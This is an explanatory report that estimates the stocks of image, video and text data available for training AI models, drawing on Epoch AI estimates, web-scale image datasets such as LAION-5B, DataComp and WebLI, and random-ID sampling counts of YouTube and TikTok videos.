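# How much image, video and audio data exists for training AI

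## What is being estimated and why

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from training data. For the language models behind chatbots, this is mostly text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Developers also add images, video and audio, which let a model handle pictures and speech and might make up for a shortage of text. Whether they can fill that gap depends first on how much of this data exists. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power, data and money going into AI, has published estimates of the amount. Its 2022 work on non-text data covered only images, and it added video and audio in 2024.

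A language model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words produced by a program called a tokenizer. In English a token averages about 0.8 of a word, so a 1,000-word article makes about 1,250 tokens. Similar programs turn images into coded patches and recordings into coded slices, which also count as tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI paper rewritten in 2024, measures data in tokens because words and bytes are worse units. Some languages put no spaces between words, and the size of a file in bytes can change by orders of magnitude with the compression method.

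A token is still not a fixed amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues write that counts differ little between common tokenizers, yet the range they give, 0.2 to 0.5 tokens per byte of text, spans a factor of 2.5. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, reports training on about 12.5 trillion tokens as counted by the model's own tokenizer, which can merge several words into one token. It estimates, from samples of English, Korean and mathematics, that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers compared. A gap of a fifth is small compared with the other uncertainties in this subject, but a token count is not exact unless the tokenizer is specified.

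### Why forecasters want the number

Developers have improved language models largely by scaling them up, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more data and more computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D tokens of data needs C = 6ND operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that, for a fixed amount of computation, the best results come at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into the formula gives

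D = √(20C / 6)

so the data a developer needs grows with the square root of the computation. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the computation of the largest models at the time of writing. By the formula, they would call for about 32 times the data.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the summary published with the revised paper, compares this growing demand with the supply. It gives an 80 per cent chance that developers will first use the whole effective stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central year. They are projected to reach that limit with a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, or about 400 trillion tokens by the formula. They would reach it sooner if they "overtrained", which means training a smaller model on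 more data than the ratio of 20 implies so that it costs less to run. Raising the ratio fivefold moves the date to 2027.

Epoch AI has given two different answers on whether images, video and audio could prevent a shortage of training data. In the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the stocks of images and video were too small to do so. According to *AI in 2030*, images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how much text an image is counted as equal to, since the tenfold figure depends on how existing tokenizers handle images and sound. The figure also holds only if training on such data brings gains comparable to those from text.

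### Stock, flow, dataset size and effective stock

Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* uses photographs of birds to explain the size of a training dataset. A person who learns from 100 different photographs has a training set of 100, no matter how often they look at each one.

Suppose that a bird-watching club has a website with 1,000 photographs on it. That is the stock. Over the next year members post another 200, which is the flow, and delete 50 old ones, so the stock ends the year at 1,150. At the start of that year a researcher had downloaded 400 photographs to train a program that names species. The dataset size is 400, and it stays 400 if the program goes through the collection five times. (Each full pass is called an epoch, which has nothing to do with the institute.)

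Estimating the effective stock takes more judgement. Suppose 700 of the original 1,000 photographs are blurred, duplicated or mislabelled, which leaves 300 good ones. If training on each of these three times is as useful as training on three different photographs, the effective stock is 900. If a fourth pass is equally useful, the effective stock is 1,200, which is more than the site holds.

Villalobos and colleagues judge that between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. They assume that training on this text repeatedly can multiply its effective size by up to five. If a fifth of a 510-trillion-token web is usable and repetition triples its effective size, the result is 306 trillion tokens, close to their published effective stock of 300 trillion.

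Estimates of this quantity can change a lot even when no new text is found. In 2022 the Epoch AI team estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to have used all of it by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues explain that two results from other researchers then changed the estimate. The first was that carefully filtered web text matched or beat curated collections of books and papers, which multiplied the high-quality stock by five. The second was that models can be trained usefully on the same data several times, which multiplied it again by between two and five. Together the two corrections raise the estimate from 10 trillion to between 100 and 250 trillion tokens, most of the way to the present figure.

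### Four circles of access

A stock also needs a boundary, and estimates draw it in four different places.

The broadest category is everything that anyone records, including security footage, backups and photographs that never leave a phone. Reinsel and colleagues, cited by Villalobos and colleagues, estimated in 2018 that the world creates, captures or copies 33 billion terabytes of data a year. If all of it were plain text, at four bytes per token, it would come to about 8 × 10²¹ tokens, some 16 million times the text on the indexed web. This comparison is nearly useless for estimating training data, because the total includes copies and does not separate text from video or anything else.

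One quantity to estimate is everything people put online, whether public or private. For text, Villalobos and colleagues multiply the number of internet users by the amount each one uploads, sum over the years, and get about 3,100 trillion tokens. Closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of 1,000 trillion, and messaging services such as WhatsApp hold about as much again. They doubt that developers will train on most of this text, because using private messages would gravely violate their senders' privacy, social media posts are probably of lower quality than web pages, and rival companies each hold a part. Even if a developer could get all of it, they calculate, this would delay the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half.

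The third circle contains what can be reached by a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Search engines find pages this way, so a search index approximates this circle fairly well. But an archive may not keep every page a crawler can reach. Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages from which most open text datasets come, holds about 130 trillion tokens by the same paper's estimate, roughly a quarter of the indexed web.

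The last quantity is the data a given company may lawfully use. No single number exists for this because it depends on the company and the country. For text, a strict lower figure comes from Common Corpus, which Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues assembled entirely from material that is out of copyright or under an open licence. They describe it as the largest open dataset for training language models. It contains about two trillion tokens, 0.4 per cent of the text on the indexed web. A company can use more than that by buying licences or relying on an exception in copyright law. A company that runs a platform may also have rights over users' uploads that no outside crawler can collect.

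Many disagreements about how much data is left come from mixing these circles. For text alone, estimates for the last three range from two trillion to 3,100 trillion tokens, so two people can quote opposite ends of that range without contradicting each other. It is easy to mix the circles even when reading a single paper. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, but that the indexed web, at 510 trillion tokens, grows by only zero to 10 per cent a year. Both estimates can be right, because most uploads go to places that search engines do not index. Comparing all uploads with the indexed web would wrongly suggest that it could double in a year.

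### The yardstick for text

The most useful figure to hold other kinds of data against is the estimate for the indexed web, about 510 trillion tokens in 2024. Villalobos and colleagues built it from three quantities. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, the plain text on an average page at 7,000 bytes, and a token at four bytes. Multiplying the central values gives

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens,

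somewhat below the published number. The authors drew many random values from the range around each quantity and took the middle of the results, and lopsided ranges probably account for the difference. The number of pages is the weakest of the three, with a range from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

| Text | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
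| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Effective stock of public text | 300 | 100 to 1,000 |

The first three intervals are meant to contain the true value with 95 per cent probability, and the last with 90 per cent. The indexed web could therefore be four times smaller or larger than its central estimate. If the world's video were found to contain twice as many tokens as its text, that difference would be well within the error of the text figure alone.

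The largest text dataset that a developer has disclosed is about 36 trillion tokens, the figure Epoch AI lists for Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025. A year earlier, the record was 15 trillion, for Meta's Llama 3. Disclosures from 2026 have not clearly passed Qwen3's total. The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports more than 35 trillion tokens. Xiaomi's card for *MiMo-V2.5* reports about 48 trillion, but that total also includes training on images and sound. Thirty-six trillion tokens is 7 per cent of the indexed web, or 12 per cent of the effective stock.

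Those percentages overstate how much human writing developers have used, because modern datasets also include text generated by other models. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, for instance, was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and its dataset included more than 8 trillion model-generated tokens.

Epoch AI's estimates of growth in language datasets run from 2.4-fold to 3.7-fold a year. At those rates, 36 trillion tokens would have become between 86 and 133 trillion by April 2026, and none of these disclosures comes near that. This doesn't show that growth has stopped, because the companies with the strongest models often publish no figure. Epoch AI estimates 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. A similar figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the training took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The model applies 5.1 billion parameters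 to each token, and dividing the operations by six times the parameters gives 160 trillion tokens. This counts every token the model processed, including repeats, so the dataset itself may be much smaller.

### The order of work

No index lists the world's images and recordings the way a search engine lists web pages, so the amount of data has to be estimated in steps. The first three are to count the images and the hours of video and audio, convert them into tokens, and discount the total for poor quality while allowing for useful repetition. Errors in these steps multiply, so an error of a factor of two in each can make the result wrong by a factor of eight. The estimate must then account for who has access to the material and add each year's new production. The last step is to judge how much the data improves a model's language ability, because even a quadrillion tokens of video won't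 relieve a shortage of text if training on them doesn't make the model better at language.

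## Counting the images on the web

Researchers estimate the number of online images in two ways. One is to add up the photographs people take or upload each year, which gives a total in the trillions. The other is to collect image links from crawled web pages and check how many lead to a usable picture, which gives totals in the billions.

### From above: uploads and industry forecasts

The Epoch AI count given above comes from the 2022 version of the paper by Villalobos and colleagues. The count combines two models, one based on uploads to popular platforms and the other on an industry estimate.

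In the platform model, each second of YouTube video counts as one image. Villalobos and colleagues start from 500 hours of new video a minute and assume that 10 to 50 per cent of those hours contain usable images, as opposed to a still background. They put the result at 120 to 620 billion images for 2022. Their inputs give less than that:

500 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 3,600 ≈ 946 billion seconds a year,

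and 10 to 50 per cent of this is 95 to 473 billion. The published range fits a rate of 650 hours a minute. That is halfway between 500 and the 800 that a footnote in the paper mentions as a possible current rate, so they may have updated the rate without changing the text.

The estimate for photographs starts with the 3.2 billion pictures a day that people shared on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook in 2015, and a guess that this had grown to between 5 and 20 billion a day by 2022. Since people share the same picture repeatedly, the estimate then divides by a number between 5 and 15, which leaves 170 billion to 1 trillion distinct photographs a year. The divisor has no cited source, and without it the total would be 1.8 to 7.3 trillion.

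The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 270 billion seconds of video and 410 billion photographs, so roughly two-fifths of the "images" in this model are seconds of video. Also counting YouTube as video would count those seconds twice unless they are removed from the image total.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the whole stock from one year's uploads by assuming that the average internet user uploads the same number of images every year, which makes each year's total proportional to the number of users. On that assumption, all the images uploaded so far come to about 13 times the uploads of 2022, or 9.48 trillion.

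The industry estimate comes from Rise Above Research, a firm that sells forecasts of how many photographs people take. Villalobos and colleagues take a figure of 50 to 200 billion images in 2022 from its work. They don't say whether this means images taken, stored or shared, but their arithmetic only works if it is a yearly figure. Multiplying the middle value, 100 billion, by about 13 gives 1.28 trillion.

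| Model | Central estimate (trillion images) | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| Popular platforms | 9.48 | 5.02 to 17.9 |
| Industry estimate | 1.28 | 0.65 to 2.58 |
| Combined | 4.36 | 8.11 to 23 |

The intervals for the platform model and the industry estimate do not overlap. Video explains only part of the difference, because the platform figure without video would still be about 5.7 trillion, more than four times the industry figure. Either the two estimates measure different things or their intervals are too narrow.

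The combined interval contains an error, since its lower end is higher than the central estimate of 4.36 trillion. The lower end was probably meant to be 8.11 × 10¹¹, not 8.11 × 10¹². In the other two rows, the central estimate is very close to the geometric mean of the two ends (for example, √(5.02 × 17.9) = 9.48). For the combined interval, the geometric mean is 13.7 trillion with the printed lower end and 4.32 trillion with the corrected one, which almost matches the published estimate. The correction also roughly fits an even mixture of the two models, which would have a lower end of about 0.75 trillion. The mixture's upper end would be about 16 trillion, not 23 trillion, so Villalobos and colleagues may have combined the models in some other way.

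The misprint also affects one of the paper's conclusions. Villalobos and colleagues write that the stock of images is three to four orders of magnitude larger than the largest training dataset at the time, which held 3 billion images. That matches the misprinted interval, whose lower end is 2,700 times the size of the dataset. With the corrected interval, the stock is between 270 and 7,700 times the size of the dataset.

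### From below: building LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, each an image with a caption found beside it. LAION, a grassroots research group, released it in 2022 and later withdrew it. The paper *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the collection was made, and a web article of the same name (Beaumont, 2022) adds some details.

LAION started from Common Crawl, which publishes a new snapshot of about three billion web pages roughly every month. A web page's code places each picture with an image tag, which contains the picture's address. Many tags also contain alt text, a short description that screen readers read aloud to blind users and that browsers show if the picture fails to load. LAION's programs searched the snapshots for image tags with alt text and found more than 50 billion candidates. A language detector then sorted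 the alt text into English, other languages and no clear language.

LAION then downloaded the pictures from their original sites, using about 300 small rented machines that could each work through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. Together they could process 290 to 430 million links a day, so 50 billion links would take four to six months. Some downloads fail, and as *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out, a site's owner may have replaced the picture at an address since the crawl.

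LAION used simple rules to remove the worst material, dropping image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with suspiciously large images and repeated web addresses.

LAION then scored how well each picture matched its caption, using CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, u, and a caption into another list, v. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

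similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near zero means they are unrelated. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. Beaumont reports choosing these limits by looking at examples. Schuhmann and colleagues report that this step removed about 90 per cent of the pairs. The final collection has 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages and 1.27 billion whose text has no clear language, such as the names of products and places.

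The size of LAION-5B depends on the chosen limits as well as on what is on the web. A lower limit would have produced a larger dataset from the same pages.

### What a looser filter finds

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, built a larger pool without using a caption score. DataComp is a competition to select the best training data, so its organisers left that choice to the entrants. They searched every Common Crawl snapshot from 2014 to November 2022 and found 88 billion distinct pairs of image address and caption. They then shuffled the list, tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion, or 42 per cent.

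Removing sexual or otherwise unsafe material left 13.6 billion pairs. Gadre and colleagues then removed images that closely matched the competition's test pictures, which left 13.1 billion. They drew 12.8 billion of these at random for the final pool, CommonPool, and published it as a list of links. As *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes, anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the web again.

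Because the list was shuffled, the 40 billion links they tried should be typical of the rest. If 42 per cent of all the links worked, the list would yield about 37 billion pairs, or 29 billion after the same removals. This is probably the best available figure for the captioned images that could be downloaded through Common Crawl at the time, though it includes many repeated pictures.

### The largest known collections

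Google has built but not released its own collections, one of them far larger than CommonPool. *PaLI* (2022) introduces WebLI, which has 10 billion images and 12 billion alt texts in 109 languages. Google trained the PaLI model on only the best-scoring tenth. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) describe a successor, WebLI-100B, with 100 billion image-text pairs. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. They took captions from page titles as well as alt text, so images without alt text could be included.

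Other collections, which researchers call interleaved, keep the pictures in place among the paragraphs of a page. They don't need alt text, because the surrounding text gives each picture its context. *OBELICS* (2023) describes a set made from English web pages, and *MINT-1T* (2024) describes one that adds PDF documents and scientific papers. The largest, *OmniCorpus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), combines English and Chinese web pages with frames from online videos. The paper reports that 10 million videos supplied an average of 210 frames each, so about 2.1 billion of the 8.6 billion images in OmniCorpus are stills from video.

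No dataset disclosed since WebLI-100B appears to be larger. The newer public sets are much smaller, and several rework older collections. *MONET* (2026) describes a set of 103.8 million pairs selected from 2.9 billion in existing datasets. *WAON* (2025) describes a set of 155 million pairs with Japanese captions, found through a new search of six Common Crawl snapshots. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a collection with 325.5 million distinct image URLs, whose largest source was DataComp's links.

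| Collection | Year | Size | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion | Image-text pairs | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| WebLI | 2022 | 10 billion | Images with alt text | *PaLI* |
| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion | Image-text pairs | Gadre and colleagues |
| OBELICS | 2023 | 353 million | Images within web pages | *OBELICS* |
| MINT-1T | 2024 | 3.4 billion | Images within web pages, PDFs and papers | *MINT-1T* |
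| OmniCorpus | 2024 | 8.6 billion | Images within web pages, and video frames | Li and colleagues |
| WebLI-100B | 2025 | 100 billion | Image-text pairs | Wang and colleagues |
| WAON | 2025 | 155 million | Japanese image-text pairs | *WAON* |
| MONET | 2026 | 104 million | Image-text pairs | *MONET* |

Adding up these rows would not give the number of images on the web, because most of the collections draw on the same archive, Common Crawl. MONET left out a filtered version of CommonPool because it overlapped heavily with LAION's data and with COYO-700M. COYO-700M is a set of 747 million images that, according to *DanQing* (2026), came from about 10 billion image-text pairs in Common Crawl.

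Gadre and colleagues left some 48 billion links untried when they built DataComp, and at their success rate about 20 billion of those would have worked. At least for captioned images, this casts doubt on Li and colleagues' 2024 claim that the supply of images from Common Crawl was close to exhaustion.

### Why trillions become billions

Epoch AI's combined estimate of 4.36 trillion images is about 750 times the size of LAION-5B, 340 times the size of CommonPool and 44 times the size of WebLI-100B. Most of the gap between the estimate and LAION-5B exists before any filtering. The estimate is 87 times the 50 billion candidates that LAION found, while the candidates are less than nine times the number of final pairs.

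Login requirements probably explain much of that factor of 87. The photographs in Epoch AI's platform model come from Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook, where people post many of their pictures in private chats or on pages that only members can see. If logins are the cause, the platforms should hold far more pictures than crawlers find there, and longer crawling should add little. WebLI-100B is weak evidence for this, because Google crawls the web for its search engine, yet its largest disclosed image set is far below the trillions. But Google may have chosen 100 billion because it is a round number, not because its crawler could reach no more.

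Comparing the number of image tags on a set of pages with the number that have alt text would show how many images lack captions. LAION and DataComp counted only images with alt text, so their starting figures of 50 and 88 billion exclude the rest. Interleaved collections can use images without alt text, yet they are not far larger than collections of image-caption pairs. This suggests that missing captions are not the main cause of the gap, but the comparison is uneven because interleaved collections also apply stricter rules to the text around each image. An image without a caption is still available to developers, who can have another model write one, as MONET did for its images.

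The number of duplicates found in a collection depends on what counts as a repeat. Li and colleagues removed repeated addresses and cut their list of downloads from 30 billion to 9.65 billion, so about two links in three pointed to a picture already on the list. That method misses copies of one picture at different addresses. DataComp's list includes such copies and can also include one address several times with different captions, so its 88 billion entries represent fewer than 88 billion pictures. Finding copies at different addresses requires comparing the image files. *OBELICS* reports that 84 per cent of the images in its collection are unique, compared with 61 per cent in Multimodal C4, an earlier collection of the same kind.

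The OBELICS team found that most images occurred once, but that a small group, mainly common advertisements and browser icons, occurred hundreds of thousands of times each. The team removed every image that appeared more than ten times, but kept those with fewer repeats because the text around them tended to differ. It also removed images with "logo", "button" or "icon" in the address, and those whose longer side was more than twice the shorter, a shape typical of banners.

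Icons also tend to be small, so size can be used to count them. OBELICS and MINT-1T both excluded images under 150 pixels. The 2026 collection built largely from DataComp's links required at least 256 pixels on the shorter side, and this rule caused the largest loss among downloaded DataComp images. By Beaumont's figures, only 1,324 million of LAION-5B's 2.3 billion English pairs have images larger than 256 pixels in both directions, so about 43 per cent would fail a similar test. (The same article also lists 1,324 million such images for the part with no clear language, which has only 1.2 billion pairs in total, so the English figures seem to have been repeated there by mistake.) Many of these small images are probably thumbnails of ordinary photographs, however, so size is an imperfect sign of an icon.

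The stages of OBELICS allow a rough estimate for the whole indexed web. The team found 3.6 billion image links on 1.1 billion pages, or about 3.3 per page. It managed to download 55 per cent of them, and 298 million distinct images remained at the end, 8.3 per cent of the original links. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. At the same rates, those pages would contain

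250 billion × 3.3 ≈ 820 billion image links,

of which about 68 billion would lead to distinct, usable pictures. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower. OBELICS covers only English pages with reasonably good text, and a larger collection would contain a larger share of repeats. Still, 68 billion is close to the size of WebLI-100B and only about a sixtieth of the combined count from above.

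## Estimating the hours of online video

Most online video is on a few large platforms that publish no catalogue, so nobody can count it from an archive of web pages, as LAION did with images. Outsiders have instead estimated the number of videos on YouTube by guessing video addresses at random and recording how often a guess leads to a video. Multiplying that number by an average video length gives an estimate of the total hours.

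Guessing is slow, but following YouTube's links from one video to related ones gives a misleading sample, because it mostly finds popular videos. *Counting YouTube Videos via Random Prefix Sampling* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2011) found that 89 per cent of the videos in a collection gathered by following links had at least 1,000 views, compared with 14 per cent in a random sample. Following links also gives no total, because there is no way to tell how many videos it has missed.

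### Guessing addresses

Every YouTube address ends in an ID of 11 characters. Each of the first ten can be any of 64 characters (capital and small letters, digits, the hyphen and the underscore), but the last can only be one of 16. The number of possible IDs is therefore

64¹⁰ × 16 = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

YouTube appears to pick an unused ID at random for each new video. Zhou and colleagues checked this on two million IDs and found every character about equally common in each of the first ten positions. If IDs are random, the share of guesses that lead to a video is also the share of IDs in use, so

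number of videos ≈ possible IDs × (hits ÷ guesses).

McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, used this method in late 2022. The technology news site TechSpot reports that they tried more than 18 trillion addresses and found just over 10,000 videos, or one for every 1.87 billion guesses. That gives

1.84 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 1.87 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.9 billion videos.

Zuckerman (2023), one of the researchers, writes in *How big is YouTube?* that each query could test about 32,000 IDs at once. YouTube's search ignores capitalization, so a string of ten letters stands for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different IDs, and 32 such strings in one query cover 32,768. At that rate, the search took about 570 million queries instead of 18 trillion. Zuckerman gives the success rate as roughly one in 50,000 queries, which taken literally would mean 11 billion videos, while TechSpot's figure corresponds to one in 57,000.

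The sampling error is small. When hits are rare and independent, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of hits. With 10,016 hits this is 1 per cent, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 9.7 to 10.1 billion videos. YouTube grew by more than this margin of error while the team collected its sample, between early October and mid-December 2022. About 26 per cent of the videos in the sample dated from that year. At that pace the site gained roughly 500 million videos in ten weeks, or 5 per cent of the total.

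### The hyphen shortcut

Zhou and colleagues had found a much faster method in 2011, called random prefix sampling. The results of a YouTube search for the first few characters of an ID include videos whose IDs start with those characters followed by a hyphen, so one query covers every possible ending after the hyphen. This probably works because the search engine treats the hyphen as a break between words.

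Take a query of four letters. A random ID matches if its first four characters are those letters, in either case, and its fifth is a hyphen. The probability is

(2/64)⁴ × 1/64 ≈ 1 in 67 million.

An average of 7.5 results per query would therefore mean 7.5 × 67 million ≈ 500 million videos, the total Zhou and colleagues estimated for May 2011. YouTube has since grown to 14.8 billion videos, so a four-letter query would match about 220, but a search returns at most 20. Researchers now use longer prefixes, such as five letters and a hyphen, which match about seven videos. Such a query still finds hundreds of thousands of times as many videos as a query made by random guessing.

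The method could be biased if the search engine left out some matching videos. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took the video IDs with their first hyphen in fifth place from three other collections. Their queries missed no more than 0.3 per cent of these, and the missing videos were very new, blocked, deleted or private. Twelve years later, McGrady and colleagues compared a prefix sample with a sample of random guesses and found the two similar enough to recommend the prefix method, which is faster. In *TubeStats and TokStats*, Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) use it for TubeStats, a public dashboard of YouTube statistics. They report that a sample takes only a few hours, although YouTube increasingly blocks automated queries.

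Both methods use YouTube's search engine, however, so comparing them can't reveal public videos that the search omits. A count from another source would help, but there isn't a good one. *TubeCensus* (Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco, 2026) compiles a list of YouTube channels from old page captures in the Internet Archive. It calculates that the creators on the list account for at least 30 to 36 per cent of all YouTube content, but that percentage relies on earlier estimates of YouTube's size.

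### From 10 billion videos to 29 billion

The sampled count had reached 13.3 billion by December 2023 and 14.8 billion by mid-2024. In April 2025, for its twentieth birthday, YouTube announced that people had uploaded over 20 billion videos. The research firm Omdia put the total at 29 billion on 30 December 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026).

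| Date | Videos (billion) | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 0.5 | Public videos | Zhou and colleagues |
| Late 2022 | 9.9 | Public videos | McGrady and colleagues |
| December 2023 | 13.3 | Public videos | Zuckerman |
| Mid-2024 | 14.8 | Public videos | TechSpot |
| April 2025 | Over 20 | Uploaded videos | YouTube |
| December 2025 | 29 | Not stated | Cyprus Mail |

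These figures don't all cover the same videos. Uploaders can make a video public, unlisted (left out of search results and recommendations) or private (visible only to the uploader and people they choose). Prefix sampling finds only public videos, because it depends on the search engine (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025, *One Platform, Four Languages*). YouTube's figure for uploads may also include unlisted and private videos, and perhaps deleted ones. Outside developers can find only public videos by searching, but Google, which owns YouTube, also stores the unlisted and private ones.

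This difference could explain YouTube's figure. Zuckerman estimated from the ages of the sampled videos that users posted over 4 billion videos to YouTube in 2023. If the public count grew by 4 billion a year from mid-2024, it would have reached about 18 billion by April 2025, and 2 billion or more hidden or deleted videos would be enough to bring the total to "over 20 billion".

Omdia's estimate of 29 billion videos is harder to reconcile with the same growth rate, which would have produced about 21 billion public videos by the end of 2025. Reaching 29 billion would have required growth of 9.5 billion a year, more than double the 2023 rate. That is possible, since YouTube was reporting over 20 million uploads a day by then, and Omdia attributes the surge to short videos, AI-generated material and expansion in India. But Omdia's public description of the report says only that it uses "an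 innovative sampling methodology", and doesn't say whether all 29 billion videos are public.

### Three estimates of the hours

The simplest way to estimate the total length of YouTube's videos is to multiply their number by their mean length. *There Are 14 Billion Videos on YouTube* (McGrady, 2024) gives the number. The mean length in the 2022 sample was 615 seconds, a little over ten minutes. This can't be the median, as some summaries call it, because 82 per cent of the videos lasted ten minutes or less. RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy* gives the median as 64 seconds.

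The mean is so much higher because a few videos are very long. In the 2022 sample, 3.9 per cent lasted an hour or more. Even if each lasted exactly an hour, they would make up 23 per cent of the total running time. The estimate of total hours therefore depends heavily on a few hundred long videos in the sample, which makes it less certain than the estimate of the number of videos.

Another estimate starts from the upload rate. Villalobos and colleagues used a figure of 500 hours of new video a minute to count images. This figure dates from 2020, according to Expanded Ramblings' *YouTube Statistics and User Count for 2024*. At that rate, uploads total 263 million hours a year. The usual calculation applies this rate to ten years of uploads.

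The broadcasting trade publication IBC quotes Omdia analyst Daoud Jackson as saying that YouTube hosts the equivalent of 280,000 years of video.

| Estimate | Calculation | Billion hours | Trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled count, early 2024 | 14 billion × 615 seconds | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| Upload rate | 500 hours a minute for ten years | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| Omdia, end of 2025 | 280,000 years × 8,760 hours | 2.5 | 8.8 |

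All three results round to 10 trillion seconds. For comparison, that is more than twice the 4.36 trillion images in Epoch AI's combined estimate.

### How independent the estimates are

The three estimates agree more closely than they should, and their agreement is reassuring only if they rest on different evidence. The estimate from the sampled count is for early 2024, while Omdia's is for the end of 2025 and counts 15 billion more videos. Yet the two differ by only about 60 million hours, so the 15 billion new videos would average only about 15 seconds each.

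McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman found that videos from 2023 were well below the average length for videos of all ages in four languages. The mean was 460 seconds for 2023 videos and 635 for all videos in English, 458 and 591 in Spanish, 373 and 619 in Russian, and 145 and 196 in Hindi. Multiplying the 2024 count by the mean length from 2022 therefore gives too many hours.

A better estimate treats older and newer videos separately. The 9.9 billion videos of late 2022, at an average of 615 seconds each, come to 1.7 billion hours. If the next 4 billion averaged between 145 and 460 seconds, they add 0.2 to 0.5 billion hours, bringing the total for early 2024 to about 1.8 to 2.2 billion. For Omdia's total to be right, the 15 billion videos added since then must average 60 to 150 seconds. That is plausible because, by Omdia's count, over 90% of new uploads are Shorts, which last three minutes at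 most.

Omdia's own figures also imply shorter videos. Dividing 280,000 years by 29 billion videos gives

8.83 trillion seconds ÷ 29 billion ≈ 305 seconds,

about half the mean in the 2022 sample. Omdia has twice as many videos at half the length, so its total comes out almost the same as the uncorrected estimate for early 2024. That match is largely luck. The two may also share a weakness, since Omdia could have drawn its sample with the same hyphen shortcut.

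The upload rate is the most useful check because it doesn't depend on random sampling. About 15 per cent of the videos in the 2022 sample dated from 2020, which implies 1.5 billion videos from that year. At the mean length of 615 seconds, they come to 256 million hours, or about 490 hours for every minute of the year, close to the upload rate of 500. The match is partly luck, because the sample leaves out private and deleted videos and the videos from 2020 may not have had the average length. Still, a large error in the sampled count would probably have produced a larger mismatch.

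The choice of ten years is much weaker. YouTube is more than 20 years old, and its upload rate has changed. Eight years at 500 hours a minute would give 2.1 billion hours, and fifteen would give 3.9 billion. Adding three years at 500 hours a minute to the sample's estimate of 1.7 billion hours for late 2022 avoids this guess and gives about 2.5 billion hours at the end of 2025. That supports Omdia's total length, but not its number of videos. It assumes that the hours uploaded each minute have not changed much since 2020.

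### TikTok

TikTok's IDs also allow random sampling, but in a different way. Each is a number of 64 binary digits, or bits, and the first 32 record the second at which someone created the post. Researchers can therefore choose a second and guess only the remaining 32 bits. The number of posts in that second is

2³² × (hits ÷ guesses),

and averaging over many random seconds gives a rate for any period, or a total for the whole life of the platform.

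There are still 4.3 billion possible endings for each second. Zheng and colleagues reduce the number by holding some of the bits constant, then try tens of thousands of endings for each second they sample. They have to test every ID with an automated web browser, so a sample takes months. Their July 2026 article on the method gives no total for TikTok. They report those results in a separate manuscript, *TokStats*, which they had submitted but not yet published when the article appeared.

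There is, however, an estimate for a single day of TikTok posts. Steel, Schirmer and colleagues (2025) collected more than 99 per cent of the posts from one full hour, and from one minute of every hour of a day. An early version of their paper puts the day's total at 117 million posts, but the journal version, *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026), puts it at 269 million. Deleted and private posts probably account for the difference. Users created 12 million posts in the full hour, but only about 5 million were still available. That ratio of 2.4 is close to the ratio of 2.3 between the two daily totals.

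For training data the smaller number matters more, since nobody outside the company can download a post that has gone. The average video lasts about 20 seconds, so

117 million × 20 seconds ≈ 650,000 hours a day,

or about 240 million hours a year. If every post were a video, TikTok would be adding almost as many hours of available video as YouTube does at 500 hours a minute.

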